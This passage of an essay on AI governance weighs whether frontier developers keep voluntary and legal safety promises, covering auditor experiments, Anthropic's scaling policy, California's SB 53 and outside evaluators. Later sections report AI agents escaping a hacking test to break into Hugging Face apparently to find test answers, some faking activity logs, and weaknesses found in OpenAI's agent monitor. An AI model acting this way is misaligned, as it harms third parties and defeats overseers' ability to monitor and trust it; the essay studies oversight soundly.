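Such experiments are better at showing what changes behaviour than at predicting how often something will happen. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to groups at random, so it is safe to conclude that hiding the threshold caused cooperation to collapse among them. The reason for the collapse, that each person bears the full cost of restraint but gets back only a small part of the benefit, would also apply to executives and larger sums. The 56 percent of unsafe choices in the race, however, depends on the payoffs the researchers chose, so it is not an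 estimate of how often a chief executive would cut a safety test short.

Executives could be more or less careful than the players in these experiments. They have lawyers, boards, months to think and a reputation to protect. But people who reach the top of a frontier developer may be unusually keen to win, and many of them believe that the winner will shape the future of humanity. A £2 prize cannot create that belief, and a short game does not give players time to hide a project, win a rival's trust or rewrite a promise that has become hard to keep.

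The danger in these games was equally mild. A student who failed to prevent the catastrophe lost only €15, so it is hard to tell from the games how people would act if they thought a mistake could kill their family.

### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with real companies and a regulator that could cut off the companies' electricity. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. The rules already included safeguards, such as a limit of three years in a row for an auditor at the same plant and the possible loss of the auditor's licence for false reports.

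The safeguards did little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. In the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, were over the legal limit. Independent engineers measured the same chimneys and found that 59 percent of readings were over the limit. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

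The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups of similar size, and for two years they changed the system for one of them:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

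False reports that a plant was within the pollution limits fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the new rules, which stopped plants from choosing or dismissing their auditors. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Duflo and her colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore ran little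 risk of these penalties if their auditors reported honestly.

A safety evaluator whom an AI developer selects, pays and can replace has the same conflict of interest that auditors in Gujarat had under the old system. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes and the safety auditors under the White House accord would have it too, unless someone other than the developer appoints and pays them. A public body could collect a fee from every developer, assign evaluators itself and have a second team repeat some of their tests. It isn't clear which of these steps matters most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

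AI is also harder to audit than a chimney. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings, but two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Evaluators who earn a bonus for matching the second team might then simply learn to agree with each other. They might also need to stay for several years to learn how a developer's systems work, which would give them more time to grow close to the company.

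Even if evaluators were honest, weak penalties would still be a problem. Gujarat's worst polluters cut their pollution because a truthful report could get them shut down. In California, a developer that had ignored its own safety framework would face at most a small fine after a truthful report.

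## The record of voluntary safety promises

Frontier developers have made public safety promises since at least 2023, and some have now come due. The companies had far more at stake than any volunteer in an experiment. But they supply most of the information about whether they kept their promises, and outsiders have only recently begun to check it.

### Eight promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers, to report publicly what the models could do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what all 16 companies had done by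 the end of 2024.

The commitments were often vaguely worded, so the researchers turned them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the text. For example, the promise to prioritise research on societal risks became four indicators, one of which was whether the company takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

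The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had the six highest scores. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. This commitment had three indicators, and across the 16 companies Wang and colleagues found evidence for only about 8 of a possible 48 points.

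These scores measure public disclosure, so a company gets no credit for work it did not disclose. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores can also be too generous, because a company earns a full point for something it would have done without the promise. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 52 percent.

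Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor them. They suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making such a promise on what they did about each part of it. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a company would behave when it believes it is close to superhuman intelligence, because none of the 30 indicators covered whether it had held a model back.

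### A fifth of the computing power, and a deadline in Paris

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured, spread over four years. The team would study how to control AI much smarter than people. Both of its leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

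OpenAI's pledge to give the team a fifth of its computing power was hard to check. The company never published the total or a schedule for handing over the team's share, and it could have counted safety work done elsewhere in the company. The pledge was also becoming easier to keep, because the total was fixed in 2023 while OpenAI's computing power kept growing. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI let the pledge lapse long before superhuman intelligence was close, apparently because of ordinary competition for scarce computing power.

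Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a risk would become intolerable, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

Most of the leading American developers published some form of safety framework by the public deadline, several of them in the last few days. Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft, said the final version would follow within three months, and took about six. The deadline did get results, but writing a framework takes little effort. Keeping the promise to abandon a model that is too dangerous would be much harder, and each company sets its own threshold for "too dangerous".

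### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy's if-then commitments required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the promise, as it stood in 2024, as one "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

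The promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards (ASL-3) for the first time. Announcing the 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. The company judged the burden of ASL-3 on its operations reasonable.

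Anthropic also changed its own rules over time. In October 2024 it admitted in its online version log that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). A new version of its policy, published the same day, allowed six months between rounds instead of three. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders of any kind. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company activated ASL-3 later that month.

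Anthropic said its 2024 slips posed minimal risk and called its 2025 change minor, and it may have been right about both. It said it had spent the three days improving the tests. But the May 2025 change relaxed a requirement just before Anthropic first had to meet it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company did this because it had learned something or because it was running out of time.

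Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic says the old policy committed it to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

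An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations involving competitors. The first two depend on whether anyone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The last row of the table shows the case that the appendix doesn't cover.

| Situation, as Anthropic judges it | What Anthropic promises |
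|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To do at least as well as those competitors, and to delay until it can |
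| A competitor has a better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | Nothing about delay |

The last row covers the race that most of the economic models describe, and Anthropic has left itself free to act in that case. In exchange, it has accepted some procedural limits. If it justifies a decision by arguing that other developers are creating the danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision, and it must publish what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to get governments to act.

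### Was the promise broken?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model of three developers partly supports this argument, since restraint by one of them still helped but brought only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

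Anthropic's other reasons come from experience. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are out before such studies finish. The company had also hoped that governments would step in by the time the safeguards became too demanding for one firm, but the American government had moved the other way. Anthropic also cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security the policy might have required was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

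Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of the pause promise could fairly reply that Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to stop whatever those rivals did was valuable because stopping alone would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before it had to act on it, which is close to a textbook case of time inconsistency. The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't control, which had no exception for careless competitors.

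In its defence, Anthropic says it always intended to revise the policy over time. It changed the policy openly, and recorded and explained the differences. It also says it could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards very loosely, but decided against this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that kind of formal compliance harder to notice than an open change.

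Anthropic seems to have followed its own rules, which is a good answer to the charge that it broke them but a weaker one to people who relied on its promise. A pledge that the company can rewrite at any time shows only what it intends today, and in 2023 Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from a promise that sounded firmer.

Later versions strengthened the policy in some respects. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. One such review was already under way as a trial, although the policy did not yet require it. Anthropic had promised to open its reasoning to criticism, and in May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, criticized the part of the first risk report on AI research, writing,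 "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected, among other things, to Anthropic's reliance on a small survey about the use of its models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The document is two pages long. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

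- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems on their own.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator does its own assessment of the controls.
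- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord improves on the 2023 promises in some ways. It applies during training, when the most capable models may exist only inside the company, and it makes identifiable people responsible. Its clause about hacking also addresses a problem that had already occurred. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

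But companies face no penalty for ignoring the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. It doesn't limit how fast anyone may go, so a company could comply fully while racing. The four layers end at the company's own board, and nothing in them requires a company to tell the public what its auditor found. Anyone who repeated the study by Wang and colleagues in 2028 might therefore have the same trouble they did.

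### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has taken a visible step towards the third layer. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access like an employee's, and mentioned the accord as one of the reasons. The accord probably deserves little of the credit, because Amodei had already promised embedded evaluators in the September essay, and Anthropic had published *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) eleven days before the signing. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

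OpenAI had also let outside groups examine its safeguards before the accord. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used until July to monitor its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected the live system, but METR hasn't verified this.

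METR's first big assessment from inside Anthropic came out on 5 November. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks there, conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

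That helps in judging the promises in Anthropic's policy, because the policy also uses roughly a doubling of progress to define a "highly capable" model. The two measures differ, since METR used a later period as its baseline and didn't attribute the whole acceleration to AI. But an outsider can now see that the company is somewhere near its own threshold, which nobody could have learned from its published policy.

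The public can't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which may well be true. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to say when they depended on the missing material.

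Another gap is harder to explain by trade secrets. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did so midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion. To keep the exact figures secret, Anthropic could have let METR see them and publish only a rough answer. Anthropic may have run out of time or found the categories hard to separate. But OpenAI promised a share of its computing power to safety in 2023 and apparently failed to deliver it, and three years later outsiders still can't check that share even at Anthropic, the company most open to them.

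*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR can't restrain Anthropic at all, because it has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could take away any power it has. Later events support part of this argument. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. But unlike the auditors in Gujarat who worked for the plants they inspected, METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed both the redactions and the job offer.

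An embedded evaluator could publicly report that Anthropic had broken a promise if the company gave it access to the relevant information, but it couldn't make the company keep the promise.

### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced what looks like the biggest sacrifice so far, a delay of at least six weeks that moved the main training run of Anthropic's next model from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz reports that the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

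It is hard to know what Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished training one generation of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that some employee would expose it. A third thought that Amodei wouldn't fake a pause yet, because he would lose trust for a small gain, but might do so in the last few months before superhuman AI. That is speculation, but it is also what we would expect from the arithmetic of Corvane's promise.

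Even a genuine delay may not slow AI down by much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's modelled estimate that the six-week delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. The project thought this slightly too low. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's staff and AI agents could keep looking for better methods while the big training run waited, and the next model would benefit from whatever they found. OpenAI's restriction of its Astra model in August had a similar weakness, because researchers put the computing power to other uses.

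The estimate comes from a model of events that have not happened yet, so the exact number of days means little. A delay of two or three days would give society almost no extra time. But the estimate measures only the delay to superhuman intelligence, and Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect the weights of its next model and improve its behaviour. Six weeks of work on that could be worthwhile even if superhuman intelligence arrived on the same date.

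Anthropic's 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones looks like a smaller promise but could have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that maintaining the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait applies to every new model and slows the process by which each one helps build the next. The AI Futures Project nevertheless advocates going much further, by pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate a slowdown with China.

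Anthropic isn't the only developer to have paused. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said in July that a security breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. An AI agent had broken in while trying to improve its score on a cybersecurity test. But OpenAI was reacting to an accident, and a company has plenty of reasons unrelated to promises to stop after an AI system breaks into someone else's computers.

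### What keeping a promise has cost

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. Developers in general have mostly kept the safety promises that required little sacrifice.

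Publishing a framework, a risk report or an account of its own late tests takes a company staff time and may be embarrassing. Letting evaluators in is somewhat more burdensome, though the company can limit the damage by deciding what they may publish. Anthropic's promise to meet ASL-3 is probably the most demanding one that clearly came due and that a developer kept, and Anthropic found the burden reasonable. OpenAI's promise of computing power would have taken a scarce resource away from its products, and by most accounts the company didn't keep it. Anthropic's promise to stop regardless of what competitors did could have made it fall behind them, and the company replaced that promise while stopping was still hypothetical.

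This pattern could be innocent, since sensible companies promise what they expect to be able to do, and most promises that survive will therefore be easy to keep. The record also doesn't show that a developer would break a hard-to-keep promise when it fell due, because no developer has yet had to give up the lead to keep its word. It does show that developers tend to drop such promises before they fall due.

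The six-week delay fits the pattern badly, and it is the best evidence that a developer will make a real sacrifice without being forced to. But Amodei describes it as a recent decision to demand a higher standard, so Anthropic wasn't keeping an earlier promise. The company chose the delay's timing, length and conditions for ending, and could have chosen otherwise without breaking its word.

The 14-day wait will be a better test, because Anthropic announced it in advance and it will apply every time the company trains a model that advances the frontier. Keeping the promise would mean leaving its strongest research tool unused for two weeks while rivals use theirs. For outsiders to learn whether the company waited, an evaluator must be able to see when its researchers started using the model and be allowed to publish that date.

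## The first year of binding law

A developer that breaks a voluntary promise may lose recruits or customers, but nobody can normally fine it. California changed this for some promises on 1 January 2026, when its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. The law lets each large developer write its own safety rules, then requires it to follow them. A watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules, but the state is not known to have fined anyone under the law.

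### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must explain, for example, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

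The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by writing a detailed framework than a vague one, which is a reason to be vague. A company can also change its framework at any time and act on the change immediately, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Corvane could drop its promise to stop training, start the training run the next day and tell the public several weeks later.

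When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed under its framework and the results. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether it follows its framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

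SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees who manage critical safety risks. Developers may not stop them from warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or the right people inside the company about a violation or a catastrophic danger, or punish them for doing so. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the protection, and the California State Assembly lists the removal of contractors among those amendments. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. But SB 53 doesn't protect them if they report a danger that breaks no rule, and it protects nobody for taking a warning to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

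### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

The first accusation came within six weeks. On 5 February, OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards were meant to protect against a model that deceives its makers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do.

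The two sides disagreed about when the framework required the safeguards. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" in its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It accepted that readers could take the wording to require safeguards for any internal use of a model with High hacking ability, but said it had meant to require them only when this ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in this sense, so it concluded that the framework didn't require the safeguards.

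OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It was more cautious about hacking, where it applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the High threshold, even though it couldn't prove it. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. If the Midas Project's interpretation is right, OpenAI would therefore have had trouble showing that it met the requirement.

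However, OpenAI published its interpretation when it released the model, before the accusation. That was more open than saying nothing, but a company that had noticed a problem might do the same to protect itself. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said he didn't find the documents ambiguous. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

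In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under SB 53. It describes three tiers of danger for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. In September, Forlini reported the Midas Project's second accusation, that OpenAI had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

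Three passages in the framework are relevant:

- On assessing risks, OpenAI writes, "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers".
- On deciding whether a risk is acceptable, it writes, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category".
- On publication, it writes, "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting".

None of these explicitly promises to publish a tier. OpenAI could argue that it reviewed the tiers privately and that the "details" it published didn't have to include them. But SB 53 separately requires a company to publish a summary of the catastrophic risks it assessed under its framework. OpenAI should therefore have published a summary if it assessed Astra for loss of control. Otherwise, it would have to explain why an assessment wasn't "appropriate and practicable" two months after some of its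 models had broken out of a test.

The accusation is weaker for hacking. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and that framework's description of "critical" closely resembles tier 3 in the newer document, so a reader could work out the missing tier. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of loss of control. The framework does cover one part of that risk, AI self-improvement, and the newer document calls the rest of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

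Both cases remain accusations by a private group. If the second is correct, OpenAI failed to write a few pages of text, which looks more like neglect than a deliberate risk. The first would be more serious, because building the safeguards might have delayed a product. Complying in either case would not have required OpenAI to give up its competitive position. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

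### Why the July attack didn't count

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models got out of the test environment and, in July, broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

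Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What happens | When the company must report it | The July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission | If it kills or injures someone | No known injuries |
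| A catastrophic risk becomes real | If harm results | No known harm on that scale |
| A developer loses control of a model | If it kills or injures someone | No known injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | If this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" | Open to argument |

Snow's conclusion is easy to accept for the first three. On the fourth, KQED explains that SB 53 excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, and Mission Local reports that some agents also faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue that faking the logs deceived the developer and that the test wasn't designed to elicit this. The state would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. Snow gave an agency's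 reading of the law, and a court might read it differently.

The exclusion is sensible because testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and a company that had to report every instance might test less. It is harder to justify once a model has left the test and entered another company's computers. The other conditions leave out near misses, partly because legislators narrowed some of the categories late in the bill's passage to incidents that cause harm.

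OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed breakouts of their own. None of these incidents triggered the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nothing suggests that OpenAI arranged its test to stay outside SB 53, so this looks like a gap in the law rather than formal compliance. But the public learned of these incidents because the companies and a victim chose to disclose them. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence didn't prove that their models had never escaped.

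### Investigators turn to older laws

Officials who wanted to act on the attack relied on more general powers. In a letter dated 4 August, attorneys general from several states told OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). At the end of September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, as part of a formal investigation (California Department of Justice, 2026).

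On 16 November, Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. The main allegation is that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026), and the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state will have to prove these allegations.

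Johnson's account of the complaint doesn't mention SB 53, so the case may never settle what that law requires. It could still matter more than a fine under SB 53, because courts can order a company to end a public nuisance. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would be harder to treat as a business expense.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentioned reports at the start of October that the inquiry was likely to escalate. The FTC can require companies to hand over documents and testify, and an order at the end of a case can impose costs and force companies to change their practices.

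The FTC's main tool is its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency can use it against a company that told customers its models were safer than it knew them to be, even if the company met every deadline in SB 53. The power is less useful against a company that takes a reckless risk in private and tells customers nothing. The investigation doesn't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

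### Europe's four months

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Refusing to sign is lawful, but Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

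OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of its framework under the European code, so the Commission could take up the dispute about missing risk tiers too. The Commission should have more information than the Californian public, because companies that follow the code send its AI Office a fuller report on each model. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself.

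The Commission doesn't have to announce its requests, so a lack of news doesn't show that it has made none. The absence of a fine after four months wouldn't mean much either. Under the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission took two years to impose a first fine on Musk's social network X after opening its case.

### Could a regulator catch a hidden breach in time?

A regulator would find it hardest to detect a breach involving a model that the company never releases. SB 53 requires a public risk report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders, so Anthropic would not have had to publish one for its Model 2. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Companies submit these summaries confidentially through a portal described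 in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Each summary's contents depend on what the company chose to assess, and OpenAI says its framework covers internal models only "in some cases".

Suppose Corvane sends in a summary and, the next day, starts using an unreleased model in breach of its framework. Its next summary is due in three months, by which time it has the three-month lead it wanted. Corvane can pick the day it starts; if the day were random, the regulator would wait six weeks on average for the next summary. Corvane also writes the summary, and lying in it would be a second violation with the same maximum fine as the first.

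The state would then need time to act. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and California announced its lawsuit four months later, even though the victim had gone public and the developer had admitted responsibility. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and withheld details of other incidents. If that is true, the state couldn't get a full account of past events even with subpoenas, let alone of a model currently in use.

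A developer may not know about an incident in time. Mission Local reports that OpenAI detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack became public. METR and Redwood Research's study of the episode covered only 18 days in June and July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, so weak monitoring can delay a report without the company breaking the law.

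A year with few sanctions is therefore limited evidence that developers complied. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer has secretly broken its framework, and a 10 percent chance that the state would catch and punish such a breach within a year. A year without a sanction should then lower the observer's estimate of a breach only to 47 percent. If the chance of catching and punishing a breach were 80 percent, the estimate should fall to 17 percent. These figures are hypothetical, but California's record so far gives little reason to think the real chance of detection is close to 80 percent.

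The year does show that a modest law can help outsiders check a developer's conduct. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's actions with a framework that the law required the company to publish and follow. But the group could examine only released models and public documents, and the most important decisions may not involve either.

In the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, Ziosi and others call the law's approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. They recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The last recommendation is the most relevant to internal use, because a company could automate its research with a model it hasn't released.

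California has begun building its own expertise. In February, Bonta said the Attorney General's office was creating an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The state must compete for the few people who understand these systems. One of the Carnegie report's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another joined Anthropic.

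Outside audits could help. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required them every year, but an annual audit could miss a three-month sprint. To stop Corvane before it gained most of its lead, the state would need an evaluator inside the company who could see which models the staff were using and report a breach within days, and a court or agency that could order a halt within weeks.

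## How developers and governments change the rules instead

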